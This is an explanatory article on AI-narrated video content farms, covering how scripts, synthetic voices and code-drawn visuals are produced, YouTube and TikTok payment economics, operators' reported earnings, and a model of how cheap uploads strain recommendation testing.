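# Synthetic-voice content farms and the economics of low-cost AI-narrated video

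## What synthetic-voice content farms are and how they make a video

Synthetic-voice content farms are video channels that publish in bulk to earn advertising income, using a language model to write the scripts and software to narrate them. They operate on YouTube, TikTok and other platforms that pay video makers for views. A typical video is an explainer, list or story, with a steady voice over a stream of pictures and no presenter.

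The older term "content farm" means an operation that produces large volumes of cheap material chosen for the traffic and ad income it will bring. It covered articles by human freelancers long before AI wrote any. A faceless channel is one whose maker never appears on camera. Many involve no AI, such as a channel where somebody reads an essay aloud over old maps. Still, AI use and facelessness are easily confused. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of YouTube accounts that switched identity, found that AI use predicted such switches and took this as a sign that faceless channels often switch, which treats AI use as a stand-in for facelessness.

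"AI slop" has no agreed meaning. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), the proceedings of a Columbia University workshop, describes it as high-volume synthetic content that people generate quickly and optimize for engagement rather than depth. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), an investigation of TikTok and Instagram for the non-profit AI Forensics, makes low quality part of the definition. A polished history video from a channel that posts five a day could be slop under the first definition but not the second, so any count of slop depends on the definition used. Stanusch and colleagues looked for synthetic images and left AI voice-overs largely out of scope, so their totals would normally exclude videos with a synthetic narrator over real footage.

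A synthetic voice, an AI-written script and mass production can each occur without the others, though people tend to treat them as one thing. Weedon and colleagues describe *Venezuela Retweets*, a news show that media organizations launched in 2024, which had synthetic anchors but used reporting by human journalists. A presenter who reads a ChatGPT script on camera uses an AI-written script but no synthetic voice. In LearnWithHasan's tutorial *Claude Code Video Editing*, the presenter records the talking and leaves the cutting, animations, sound effects, thumbnail and upload to an AI agent, so almost everything except the voice is automated. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a student in the Philippines featured in Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*, makes kitten cartoons with computer voices, but he thinks up the dialogue himself and finishes only one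 or two clips a day.

### From Demand Media to cheap voices

Early content farms relied on human writers. In the late 2000s the American company Demand Media used algorithms to find search terms for which advertisers paid well, then paid freelancers $15 to $20 per piece to cover them. It published more than 4,000 articles or videos a day, according to a 2009 *Wired* report that Zou and Xu cite in *After One-Click Video* (2026). In February 2011 Google announced Panda, a change to its search ranking aimed at low-quality sites of this kind, which were vulnerable because they depended on search traffic. The change affected about 11.8 percent of US queries.

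Video makers used synthetic narration well before it sounded natural. In the late 2010s, some YouTube channels used robotic voices to read out threads from the forum site Reddit, often over video game footage. A person still had to find or write the text.

After late 2022, OpenAI's ChatGPT let anyone generate scripts for very little money, and speech models that appeared from 2023 on could produce narration that passed for a human voice. Press stories about AI-automated YouTube channels followed, and in 2025 Merriam-Webster named "slop" its word of the year. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) points out that TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram fund such content through their payment programs while developing their own AI creation tools.

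### One video, step by step

An operator making, say, a ten-minute video on why Roman concrete has lasted starts by finding out what people want to watch. Search suggestions, trend charts and the view counts of rival channels help identify a subject, ideally one with many searches and few good videos. Beginners already know the term for this, a "content gap". One user, whose request appears in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), asked an AI agent for a niche "based on content gap" for a faceless channel made entirely with free AI tools, and hoped to earn money within two months. The user's only editing skill was importing and exporting files in CapCut, a video editor.

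At this step the person may just approve one suggestion from a list, and even that can be automated. Stanusch and colleagues describe AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that can research trends, draft posts and schedule them from a single prompt.

Next comes the script, which takes roughly 1,500 words for ten minutes of narration. The operator gives a language model the topic, length and tone, and perhaps the transcript of a video that did well elsewhere. Working in two passes helps. *Code2Video* (Chen, Lin and Shou, 2025) describes a research system for teaching videos that first drafts an outline, with the order of the sections and the intended audience, and then a storyboard that pairs the spoken lines with animations. A content farm also has to match narration to visuals, because every sentence needs something on screen. The operator is left to check whether the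 claims about volcanic ash and lime are true, but nothing in the process requires it.

The operator then pastes the script into a text-to-speech service, picks a voice and receives an audio file. A careful operator listens to all of it, respells mispronounced names and regenerates the bad sentences. The audio sets the timing for the rest of the video, since each picture has to last as long as its sentence.

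Pictures come from one or more of the four sources compared below. Editing software or a short program lines them up with the narration, adds captions and music, and exports the file. A person may or may not watch the result through once. Putting the video together used to be the slow part. Zou and Xu, whose team makes short videos professionally, needed five days to make five minutes of science video built on motion graphics.

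The title and thumbnail take little work relative to how much they matter. Platforms first show a new video to a small audience, and according to Zou and Xu, the cover and the first three seconds are what this trial can measure. A language model can generate twenty titles and an image model several thumbnails, and the operator chooses among them. Uploading the video requires a form with a description, ad settings and a declaration about altered or synthetic content. Software can fill in most of the form, but the account still needs a human owner to receive the money.

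An operator can reuse a video by translating it. A language model turns the script into Spanish or Hindi, text-to-speech reads it out, and a voice clone (a synthetic voice built to sound like a particular person) can keep the same narrator in every language. The pictures stay the same, except for any words in them. Translation changes the length of sentences, so a person or program has to show the pictures for longer or trim the text. An operator who does not speak the new language has no good way to check the result.

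### How text becomes a voice

Text-to-speech software must first work out how the written text should be spoken. "St. Peter's, 1506" should be read as "Saint Peter's, fifteen oh six", and "lead" sounds different as a metal and as a verb. Older systems did this with hand-written rules and a pronouncing dictionary. Newer ones learn most of it from transcribed recordings.

The larger change is in how software makes the sound. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) traces the path from rule-based methods to large generative models. In concatenative synthesis, engineers cut recordings of a speaker into fragments, which software joined into new sentences. The joins were audible, and the intonation was wrong because each fragment kept the tone of its original sentence. Statistical parametric synthesis replaced the fragments with a mathematical model of speech. It was smoother,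 more compact and quicker to adapt to a new voice, but it tended to average many ways of saying a phrase, which made the speech flat and slightly muffled.

Many current systems borrow their method from language models. A neural codec, a network trained to compress audio, converts each short slice of speech into a few entries from a fixed list of codes, so that a recording becomes a string of symbols much as a text does. A second network then learns to continue such strings. In simplified form it estimates

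p(a | x, s) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, x, s)

where x is the text, s is a short sample of the desired voice and aₜ is the audio code at position t. The software draws one code after another from these probabilities, and the codec's decoder turns the finished string back into sound. With a different sample s, the same text comes out in a different voice, which is how cloning works. The approach became prominent with a 2023 paper on what its title calls "neural codec language models"; *DLLM-TTS* (2026) lists that paper and a run of successors through 2025. Another family, to which F5-TTS (2024) belongs, begins with random noise and refines a whole passage over several steps by a technique called flow matching.

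Synthetic voices lost their robotic quality partly because the software no longer joins fragments of speech. It also picks one plausible reading of a sentence instead of averaging all of them, so pitch and pace vary as they do in a person's speech. The models have also learned from a great deal of speech. BASE TTS, an earlier system mentioned in *A Unified Neural Codec Language Model for Selective Editable Text to Speech* (2026), has a billion parameters and was trained on 100,000 hours of data, which would take more than eleven years to play continuously. The software still makes mistakes with rare names and odd abbreviations.

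Voice conversion changes who seems to be speaking in existing speech, so a person still performs the lines. Voice cloning generates speech from new text, using a numerical description of a particular speaker. A content farm can use either, but a stock voice from a menu is enough for most narration.

### Four ways to fill the screen

| Pictures | How they are made | Good for | Common faults |
|---|---|---|---|
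| Stock footage | A person or program searches a library by keyword | Places, people, weather | Clips that fit a word but miss the point; the same clips on many channels |
| Still images | Archives or an image model supply pictures, and the editor adds slow zooms | History, biography, stories | Invented details that look like a record |
| Video models | A model generates a short clip from a description | Scenes nobody could film | Garbled lettering; people and objects that change between clips |
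| Code | A language model writes a program that draws each frame | Diagrams, formulas, charts, text | Overlapping labels; objects outside the frame |

For the concrete video, stock footage can show the Pantheon and a video model can show workers mixing mortar, but neither helps much with the chemistry. When Chen and colleagues tried Google's Veo 3 on teaching topics in 2025, it often produced pictures that drifted and text that was blurred or corrupted. Its clips in their study lasted eight seconds, so a ten-minute video would need 75 of them, all matching. Newer models give the maker more control. According to *Seedance creates new movie-making interface*, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 accepts images, video, audio and text together, so an operator can supply a reference for the look and movement of a scene.

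Generating the images with code avoids the matching problem. At 30 frames a second, a ten-minute video has 18,000 frames, and the program needs a rule that determines the picture at any moment, including where a label is, how far an arrow has moved and how transparent a shape is. The Chinese technology site DoNews describes the method this way in *Opus5.5真能拍电影，Seedance危险了*. The language model writes the rule as code, and ordinary rendering software computes the frames. Text stays sharp, and anyone who finds a wrong date can change it in the code and render the video again.

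Getting the code right takes several rounds. Much of the research uses Manim, a Python animation tool known from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. When the code crashes, the system built by Chen and colleagues first tries to repair the faulty line and its neighbors, then the block of code for that spoken line, and rewrites the section only as a last resort. To keep objects apart, the system divides the screen into a six-by-six grid, and the language model names a cell instead of estimating coordinates. A second model then checks the rendered video for overlapping objects and empty areas.

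A program can run without errors and still produce a bad picture, because faults such as overlapping labels don't trigger an error message. In *ManimCode*, Liang and Liao (2026) therefore recorded a large model as it wrote animations, rendered them, reviewed eight frames from each and revised the code. They then used the records to train a four-billion-parameter model to do the same. The smaller model's programs rendered successfully for 96.6 percent of 500 test requests, up from 52.6 percent before the training. The typical program in their collection has 88 lines and produces 16.7 seconds of video, so the concrete video would need about 36 programs. *See Before You Code* (2026), which presents a similar system, still recommends that a human review the final content.

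The technique was in use before it became popular. Remotion makes a tool that renders video from code, and a sample prompt in its *launch video on x* lists Opus 4.6 among current models and sets scene lengths in frames, including one scene of 140 frames (4.7 seconds). The technique spread widely in autumn 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Two days later, the Chinese AI news outlet 量子位 described feeds full of code-drawn clips, including a 78-second animation that took 45 minutes to make (*Opus 5.5代码直出视频刷屏！审美暴打GPT*, 2026). According to Zou and Xu, ready-made instruction packs for "one-click video" were soon on every platform. No platform has published numbers, and Zou and Xu base their account of the scale on their own observation as people in the trade.

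By November the demonstrations included sound. A developer quoted in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5.5实测曝光* (2026) presented a 66-second film whose pictures, music and effects all came from code. It took two hours and 40 minutes of unattended work by what the developer said was an unreleased Anthropic model. Makers also combine methods. DoNews describes a short film whose maker spent five minutes on the instructions before going to bed, using the image generator Midjourney for the stills and Opus 5.5 to plan the shots and write the code for movement and cuts.

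For *30 Creators Tested What Claude Opus 5.5 Can Do*, the newsletter writer Karo (2026) had people ask the model for a 15-second video in one vague sentence. The 21 who scored their own results gave a median of 6 out of 10. Karo concluded that such a prompt often produces a decent first draft but rarely a finished video. One participant revised her draft and raised her score from 5 to 7.5. A content farm can skip that revision if the first draft earns enough money.

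### Other uses of the same voices

Most synthetic narration technology has uses unrelated to farming views. Blind people have relied on screen readers for decades, even when the voices were poor, and read-aloud functions help people with dyslexia. Researchers also work on rebuilding the speech of people with dysarthria, a loss of control over the speech muscles. *Transcript-Free Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech via Speech Feature Conditioning* (2026) refers to two such systems from 2024 and 2025. Dubbing lets a small channel reach viewers who do not share its language, and a teacher who checks the translation with a native speaker does the last step of the concrete video properly.

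Some makers cannot use their own voice, or have reasons not to. They may have a speech impairment, dislike how they sound, work in a second language or want to keep their hobby from an employer. Others face greater danger. The synthetic anchors of *Venezuela Retweets* helped shield the journalists whose reporting they presented. Weedon and colleagues recount that after Turkish authorities jailed the opposition leader Ekrem İmamoğlu in March 2025, crowds of protesters heard a speech his party had made with an AI version of his voice.

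## What a channel costs to run and what it earns

A new channel earns nothing from YouTube's ads until it joins the YouTube Partner Program, through which YouTube shares advertising income with eligible channels. To join, a channel needs 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in the past 12 months or 10 million views in the past 90 days on Shorts, YouTube's vertical videos of up to three minutes. YouTube announced in August 2026 that both viewing requirements will double for new applicants on February 1, 2027. If people watch an average of four minutes of a ten-minute video, a channel needs 60,000 views to meet the current viewing-hours requirement and will need 120,000 to meet the new one.

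### From a view to a payment

YouTube pays a channel 55 percent of the net revenue from ads on its long videos. Ads on Shorts run between videos, so YouTube pools the revenue each month, sets some aside for music licensing and divides the rest among channels by their share of views in each country. Each channel keeps 45 percent of its allocation. In YouTube's hypothetical example, a country's Shorts bring in $100,000 from 100 million views, and $90,000 remains after music costs. A channel whose Short got a million of those views is allocated 1 percent of the $90,000, or $900, and keeps $405.

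Actual payments for Shorts may be lower. The blog post *How Much Money Does YouTube Pay For 1 Million Views (2026)* (Khan, 2026) estimates that Shorts earn $50 to $200 per million views and long videos earn $2,500 to $5,000. Viewing time explains part of the gap, because it takes far more Shorts to fill an hour. According to PPC Land's *YouTube cuts Shorts pay for channels under 10M views from February 2027*, Shorts in the United States caught up with long videos in revenue per hour watched in the third quarter of 2025.

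When creators are paid from a pool, each one's pay also depends on how much the others produce. TikTok used to pay American creators from a fixed fund of $200 million, and Zou and Xu recount that one well-known creator's pay fell from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per 1,000 views as more people joined. YouTube's pool grows with ad sales, so more cheap Shorts lower the rate only if they increase views faster than ad sales.

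People in the trade compare channels by RPM, a channel's income per 1,000 views after the platform has taken its share. Advertisers use CPM, the price of showing an ad 1,000 times, before YouTube takes anything. YouTube's *Understand ad revenue analytics* gives the example of a video with 5,000 views. A thousand of those views include one ad and another 500 include two, so YouTube shows 2,000 ads. The advertiser pays $7, which makes the CPM $3.50. The channel's 55 percent comes to $3.85, and spread over all 5,000 views, that is an RPM of only $0.77. In general,

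RPM from ads = 0.55 × CPM × average number of ads per view

Subscriptions and viewers' payments to the channel can add to ad revenue. Longer videos can earn more from ads because YouTube allows ad breaks in the middle of a video only if it lasts eight minutes or longer, which gives operators a reason to stretch a six-minute subject to ten. Aditi (2026) argues in *YouTube RPM Benchmarks by Niche* that RPM from ads can't exceed 55 percent of CPM, but that is true only if the average view has no more than one ad, and a long video can have several.

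Only a channel's owner and YouTube can see its RPM, so most published tables are guesswork. AIR Media-Tech's *How Much Does YouTube Really Pay in 2026?* (2026) is more useful because the company had access to the private dashboards of 300 channels it works with. From May 2025 to May 2026, their median RPM was about $2.30. Education and science channels had a median of $10.22, gaming channels $2.05 and children's channels $0.33. Rates also varied with advertisers' budgets and were $1.56 in January and $2.35 in November.

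A content farm that makes science explainers shouldn't count on the $10 education figure. The middle half of education channels ranged from $2.31 to $19.50, and putting AIR Media-Tech's median ad price and ad frequency into the formula above gives only about $4.60. Subscriptions may account for some of the difference, and the product of two medians doesn't necessarily equal the median of the product. The sample also leaves out channels with fewer than 10,000 subscribers, which includes most beginners.

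The viewer's country can affect earnings even more than the video's subject. *Decolonial Discourse in Postcolonial Contexts* (2026) gives reported payouts per 1,000 impressions of $0.42 in Pakistan, $0.52 in Bangladesh, $0.96 in India and about $12 in the United States. At those rates, an American impression pays nearly 30 times as much as a Pakistani one, wherever the video's maker lives. An operator who translates the Roman concrete video into Hindi can reach a very large audience but earns much less per view.

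According to *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), TikTok pays only accounts that are based in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, South Korea, France or Brazil and have over 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. The study assumes a rate of $0.50 to $1.00 per 1,000 views.

### The 2026 change to view counts

On August 24, 2026, YouTube began counting a view from the first frame of any video, even one that starts playing because a cursor is resting on its thumbnail. It kept the older measure as "engaged views", which requires a person to click on the video or keep watching past the first seconds (YouTube, 2026). Payments still depend on engaged views, and YouTube says its recommendations have not changed. According to The Next Web's *YouTube view counts will rise on 24 August*, a person had generally needed to watch a long video for about 30 seconds to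 count as a view, although YouTube never published the threshold. YouTube had already started counting Shorts views from the first frame in March 2025.

YouTube wanted creators to be able to show sponsors numbers that compare well with those on other platforms. The Next Web reports that a developer called Theo, who had 100,000 views, lost a deal to a creator who offered 70,000 views on X for half the price. X counts a view after two seconds.

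Many creators expected the change to favor AI slop. Mendez, in *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*, reported fears of a deluge, and Newsshooter complained that platforms were putting quantity before quality. One creator quoted by The Next Web argued that a minimum watch time had penalized thumbnails that drew clicks but didn't keep people watching, so clickbait would now be penalized less. *The truth about the change in YouTube view counts*, a post on the Privacy Forum mailing list, also predicted more automated slop, but noted that only the public numbers would change.

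A higher public view count doesn't by itself earn a farm more from ads, which removes most of the direct incentive to raise it. But it may make it easier to sell a sponsorship, a course or the channel itself to somebody who looks only at public views.

The change also makes outside estimates of income less reliable. Creators guessed that public counts would rise by 30 to 40 percent, and anyone who multiplies the new counts by an old RPM will overestimate income by the same proportion. *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy* describes an earlier, opposite case, in which Geerling's counted views fell by 40 to 50 percent but his revenue did not fall with them, so his RPM almost doubled.

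### Production speed and the cost of one video

Zou and Xu's team used to take five days to make a five-minute science video. It now makes three to five a day, with Zou checking each one, or about twenty a day when it skips quality checks and only wants the videos to look good. That is 15 to 25 times the old rate with checks and about 100 times without them. Checking now takes at least three quarters of the time spent on a video. The team reported these figures itself, and its members have made short videos professionally for more than ten years. A beginner may be slower, particularly at noticing mistakes.

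The ten-minute video on Roman concrete is a worked example in which all prices are assumed. The script has 1,500 words, or about 9,000 characters with spaces. At $0.20 per 1,000 characters, text-to-speech costs $1.80, or 18 cents per finished minute. The language model costs $0.50, and stock footage and generated images cost $5, which brings the software bill to $7.30.

Human time can be estimated from Zou and Xu's speeds. If one person works an eight-hour day, four checked videos a day means two hours each, and twenty unchecked videos means 24 minutes each. Those videos are five minutes long, so a ten-minute one might take twice as long. The number of views needed to recover the cost is then

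break-even views = cost ÷ RPM × 1,000

| Version of the video | Labor | Total cost | Views needed at RPM $0.50 | At RPM $2.30 | At RPM $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked, $20 an hour | $16.00 | $23.30 | 46,600 | 10,100 | 2,330 |
| Checked, $20 an hour | $80.00 | $87.30 | 174,600 | 38,000 | 8,730 |
| Unchecked, $3 an hour | $2.40 | $9.70 | 19,400 | 4,200 | 970 |
| Checked, $3 an hour | $12.00 | $19.30 | 38,600 | 8,400 | 1,930 |

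The synthetic voice accounts for 8 percent of the cost in the first row and 2 percent in the second. Even at ten times the assumed price, it would cost only $18. It saves labor, since an hour spent recording and editing the operator's own narration would cost $20 at the higher wage. Once the voice is synthetic, fact-checking is by far the largest expense left to cut, and cutting it doesn't reduce the ad income from viewers who don't notice the mistakes.

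Real costs can be higher. Adavia Davis, an American operator, told Fortune that his six-hour narrated videos cost as little as $60, and he estimated about $110 for each video on a World War II history channel he admired. At an RPM of $2.30, those videos would need about 26,000 and 48,000 views to break even. Before ChatGPT, freelancers charged from under $30 to more than $100 per video, according to Jordan News' 2022 report *You too can strike it rich on YouTube*. So AI has not clearly made each video cheaper, but it has made videos faster to produce and, in Davis's case, much longer. Davis said he switched to AI because he had to wait for scriptwriters.

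Some operators avoid nearly all of these costs by taking somebody else's video. Tang and Wikström, communication researchers at Queensland University of Technology, interviewed makers of AI content and describe people who download a popular clip from Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. They mute it, add AI narration in French, Indonesian or Swedish, and post it on TikTok. The dubbing is clumsy and the subtitles are full of errors, but many of these videos get hundreds of thousands of views.

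### Many failures and a few hits

Most videos never get near 10,000 views, so an operator has to judge profit across the whole collection. Suppose somebody makes 100 unchecked videos at $23.30 each, for a total of $2,330. Ninety of them get 1,000 views, nine get 30,000 and one gets a million. At an RPM of $2.30, each of the ninety earns about a tenth of what it cost, but all 100 together earn $3,128, a profit of about $800. Without the million-view video, the operator would lose almost $1,500.

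With the same audience, 100 checked videos would lose $5,600. Checking would pay only if it made the audience 2.8 times as large, and there is no obvious reason why correct dates would attract that many more viewers.

The operator can't know in advance which video will take off. If each video has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one hit in n videos is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 18 percent after 20 videos and 63 percent after 100. More than a third of operators would still have no hit after 100 videos, even if all were equally skilled.

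Independence is a generous assumption, since YouTube's system uses the performance of a channel's earlier videos. AIR Media-Tech found that gaming and education channels with over 1,000 videos get 11 to 18 times fewer views on new uploads than channels with under 50. The company attributes this to accumulated weak videos narrowing the audience, but channels with large archives may also simply be older and past their peak. If the company is right, spreading videos over several channels makes sense, and many operators do this. Davis runs five active channels, and some of the people Tang and Wikström studied manage dozens of accounts.

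That strategy will soon become riskier for Shorts. From February 2027, a channel will receive money from the Shorts pool only in months when it has had at least 10 million views over the previous 90 days. An operator with five channels at 4 million views each would get nothing from the pool, while one with all 20 million views on a single channel would keep a share. PPC Land points out that a channel can swing between 4 million and 30 million views from one quarter to the next without changing anything. The rule does not apply to income from long videos.

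Earnings on YouTube were very uneven long before code-generated video. Zou and Xu cite a 2018 analysis by Mathias Bärtl in which the top 3 percent of channels received more than 85 percent of views. Among AIR Media-Tech's 300 channels, all of which had already qualified for payment, the top tenth received 58 percent of the ad revenue and the bottom half shared 4 percent.

### What operators say they earn

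*This 22-year-old college dropout* (Roytburg, 2025), a Fortune profile of Davis, describes the best-documented case involving synthetic narration. His most lucrative channel, "Boring History", publishes documentaries for people to fall asleep to. Anthropic's Claude produces the scripts and visuals, and a synthetic British voice from ElevenLabs reads the scripts. Davis said his channels bring in $40,000 to $60,000 a month and cost about $6,500 to run, mostly in salaries.

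Fortune saw screenshots of Davis's dashboards and recent payout records, which supported a gross income of about $700,000 a year. This is much better evidence than most such stories have, though it supports his revenue more than his costs. His portfolio also includes Minecraft, prank and animal channels, so the total doesn't show what narration alone earns. Davis said his videos average about 2 million views a day. That implies an RPM of roughly $0.67 to $1.00, less than half of AIR Media-Tech's median, so his income depends more on volume than on a good rate.

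Other stated incomes have less behind them:

- Mark Lawrence I Garilao, the student in the Philippines with the kitten cartoons, told NPR that he made $9,000 in May 2025, his best month. His videos are AI comedy clips, not narration. In the story that Michigan Public carried, he said that adding characters from a popular meme had boosted that month's income.
- An operator called Xiaonan, who runs six TikTok accounts, said he earned more than $5,500 from the platform in one July. Tang and Wikström report that he gave the figure during a live-streamed tutorial, to an audience he hoped would pay for his advice.
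- A man in Arizona whose AI video of a kangaroo at an airport went viral told the Washington Post anonymously that he had made $15,000 in commissions in three months, as quoted in FlowingData's *Business of making AI slop videos* (2025). That was a visual joke too.

These stories all suffer from survivorship bias because they draw conclusions from people who succeeded, while the others have dropped out of sight. A student who made 60 videos about the Roman Empire and stopped is unlikely to be profiled. In the example above, a reporter who looked for operators with a million-view video would find only the lucky ones, whose methods were the same as everyone else's. Calculating a fair success rate would require a list of everyone who started, including those who never qualified for payment, and no platform has published one. Outsiders such as the video-editing company Kapwing can estimate earnings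 only for visible channels.

Top earners can be a misleading guide to what a typical account makes. *Foreign influencer operations* used view counts to estimate the incomes of pro-China influencers on TikTok, who are not AI farms. The leading account made an estimated $62,000 to $125,000 a month, while the median was roughly $400 to $800.

Even small amounts can be attractive where wages are low. Garilao said his $9,000 was more than a year's pay in the kind of entry-level job he could expect after graduating, so that job would pay less than $750 a month. At an RPM of $2.30, a channel would need 326,000 views a month to gross $750. Ad prices depend on where the viewers are and labor costs on where the maker is, so the most favorable combination is a maker in a poorer country with an American audience. However, YouTube's parent company, Google, withholds US tax on income from American viewers.

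Many of the makers Tang and Wikström observed came from India, Vietnam and China. Some also drove for Uber or sold goods on the street, and a stay-at-home mother preferred making AI videos to driving or delivering food. At a wage of $3 an hour, even the checked version of the concrete video costs less than the unchecked version at $20 an hour. Operators paying low wages could therefore afford more checking, but skipping it still halves the cost.

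### Courses, sponsors and channel sales

Established human creators often earn more from sponsors than from ads. According to Creator Handbook's *Making AI video content for YouTube*, makers of AI videos generally have to rely on ad income because audiences don't form the attachment to them that advertisers pay for. Affiliate links, which pay a commission when a viewer buys a product, depend less on viewers knowing the creator. In March 2026, YouTube opened its own affiliate program to channels with as few as 500 subscribers, half the number it requires for a share of ad income.

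An operator can also sell the whole channel. Davis sold his first one to a brand that used it to advertise a product, and has since sold others with between about 400,000 and just over a million subscribers. He said these purchases rarely work out for the buyer. The new owner gets subscribers who signed up for something else. The many channels that *Chameleon Channels* found had changed identity have the same problem.

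Some channel operators also make money by teaching others. Davis sells an online course, and his business partner built TubeGen, the software that produces their videos. Xiaonan and two partners sell classes, and he charges for access to a chat group where he shares prompts, headlines and ways around platform rules. Many of his students are housewives, unemployed people and college students. Teaching is a more dependable business than making videos, because students pay whether or not their channels succeed. But it also creates competitors. After Davis posted a promotional video showing how he made his sleep documentaries with TubeGen, scores of imitators appeared within days. He called posting it his biggest career mistake.

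This trade is older than ChatGPT. In 2022 the NZ Herald described Dejan Nikolic, a Serbian who had promoted "YouTube automation" since 2019, when it meant hiring freelancers. He had four channels with unseen narrators, but he said 70 percent of his income came from a $995 course on running such channels. He said he made $1.4 million in 2021. If the 70 percent share applied to the whole year, he sold nearly 1,000 courses.

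The Spokesman-Review's *Striking it rich on YouTube is not as easy* describes a customer in the same market, a man named Mitchell, who spent around $15,000 on courses, mentors and freelancers and said all he got out of it was "an empty wallet". The courses taught him little, some of the freelancers stole content, and the growth tactics got him into trouble with YouTube.

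## Mathematical models of recommendation when videos become cheap

An operator who uploads 100 cheap videos hoping for one hit relies on the platform to test all 100 on its users, and each test takes a few seconds of somebody's time. Zou and Xu argue that free platforms can't sustain this testing once videos become cheap enough, and they illustrate the argument with a small mathematical model.

### How a feed tests a new video

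A feed has no viewing record for a new video, which researchers call the cold-start problem. Instagram's *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025) describes a common solution. Instagram shows a new reel (a short video) to the account's followers and to a small group of other people who seem likely to enjoy it. It then shows the best performers to a slightly larger group, the best of those to a larger one still, and so on. According to ETCentric's *YouTube Unravels Shorts, Demystifying Discovery Algorithm*, YouTube's Todd Sherman has said that Shorts may get a "seed audience", after which traffic grows or tapers off.

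Instagram does not give the sizes of these groups. Zou and Xu use 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers as an illustration. A video moves up to the next group only if it beats the average for similar videos. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026), which simulates such a platform, also starts with about 100 showings, followed by about 500, but those numbers are assumptions too.

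### Attention as a fixed budget

Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention. Zou and Xu apply this to test views. Each one gives the platform a little information about a video's quality, and the information is noisy, since somebody who swipes away may simply not be in the mood. If a test view yields c bits of information on average, the platform has εX test views a day and N new videos arrive, then

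information per new video ≤ c × εX ÷ N

Users' time limits how many test views a platform can give new videos, so each video gets fewer as cheap production increases the number of uploads. A platform with 10 million test views a day can show 100,000 new videos to 100 viewers each, but a million new videos to only ten viewers each.

The platform then has two bad choices. It can keep the total number of test views fixed and judge each video on fewer viewers, which makes luck more important. Suppose viewers finish good videos 50 percent of the time and mediocre ones 40 percent, and a video advances if at least 45 percent of its test viewers finish it. Good videos start at 5 percent of the supply, and their number doesn't grow. With these assumed figures, a single round of testing gives the following results:

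| New videos | Test viewers per video | Good videos that advance | Mediocre videos that advance | Good share of those advancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 100 | 86% | 18% | 20% |
| 10 times as many | 10 | 62% | 37% | 0.8% |
| 100 times as many | 1 | 50% | 40% | 0.06% |

Alternatively, the platform can keep 100 test viewers for every video and have users spend more of their time on untested videos. If users spend 10 percent of their time on these videos at first, they spend 30 percent when supply triples and all of it when supply reaches ten times its original level. A platform can compromise between the two approaches, but then it has some of both problems.

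Even if the test stays accurate, the rarity of good videos causes trouble. In Zou and Xu's example, 90 percent of good videos advance and 10 percent of mediocre ones do. If g is the share of good videos in the supply, Bayes' formula gives

P(good | advances) = 0.9g ÷ (0.9g + 0.1(1 − g))

If 100,000 new videos include 5,000 good ones (5 percent), the test passes 4,500 of the good videos and 9,500 mediocre ones, so about 32 percent of the videos that advance are good. If supply grows a hundredfold but there are still only 5,000 good videos (0.05 percent), the same 4,500 advance with 999,500 mediocre ones, and less than 0.5 percent of the videos that advance are good.

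The example covers one round, but platforms use several. Three independent rounds of the same accuracy would raise the good share back to about 27 percent, so the rarity of good videos alone doesn't make the system fail. The difficulty is getting enough test views for that accuracy, since giving ten million videos 100 first-round viewers each takes a billion views. The rounds also may not be independent, because a misleading opening that gets a video through one round will probably get it through the next.

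### The simulation

Zou and Xu's simulation combines scarce test views with the dilution of good videos. Each video initially gets 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers in the three successive rounds, and the total number of test views in each round is fixed. Good videos again start as 5 percent of the supply.

Good videos make up almost all of the top group until supply triples. Their share falls to about 12 percent at ten times the original supply and about 0.1 percent at a hundred times. If good videos increase as fast as the rest, they still make up only about 10 percent of the top group at a hundred times the original supply. This is twice their share of uploads, so three rounds of testing do very little to select them.

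Zou and Xu halved and doubled each parameter in turn. Depending on the change, good videos fell below half of the top group when supply reached between about three and forty times its original level. Doubling the share of good videos, the gap in completion rates and the number of test viewers together raised this threshold to between fifty and nearly two hundred times, but users would have to spend 20 percent of their time on test views. Whether the system fails soon or only in an extreme case therefore depends heavily on the parameters chosen.

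The worst result comes from videos built to suit the test. If all the added videos just pass the bar, good ones make up about 7 percent of the top group when supply has only tripled. More test viewers would not help, because these videos perform well on what the platform measures. For example, a video on Roman concrete with a dramatic opening and invented chemistry can pass, while an accurate one that starts slowly fails. Zou and Xu describe this as a fall in the mutual information between the metric and true quality, which means a good score becomes weaker evidence of a good video.

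### How well the assumptions hold

The parameters are illustrative, and Zou and Xu's account of how platforms test videos comes from their work in the industry. They chose a hundredfold increase in supply because their own team works about a hundred times faster when it skips quality checks. But a platform's supply would grow that much only if its other makers also sped up or a great many new ones joined.

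One large platform was still far from that in 2025. In *Scale over Preference*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the video company Kuaishou, analyzed a Chinese platform with over 400 million daily users. AI videos made up about 30 percent of uploads in its Local Life channel. Even if none of them replaced human-made videos, supply had grown by a factor of only 1.4. The data end in May 2025, well before the wave of code-generated video that prompted Zou and Xu's paper.

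Attention can also grow. Instagram reported that time spent on video rose by a double-digit percentage in the year to late 2024, which helps but is small compared with a tenfold rise in uploads. A platform can also set aside more of its existing attention for testing. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) describes a month-long experiment on a service with billions of users, in which a slot reserved for new material reduced short-term engagement only slightly. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) found that reserved slots increased the number of items that later attracted an audience. However, the slot in the first experiment also encouraged people to upload more, so N rose along with the test budget.

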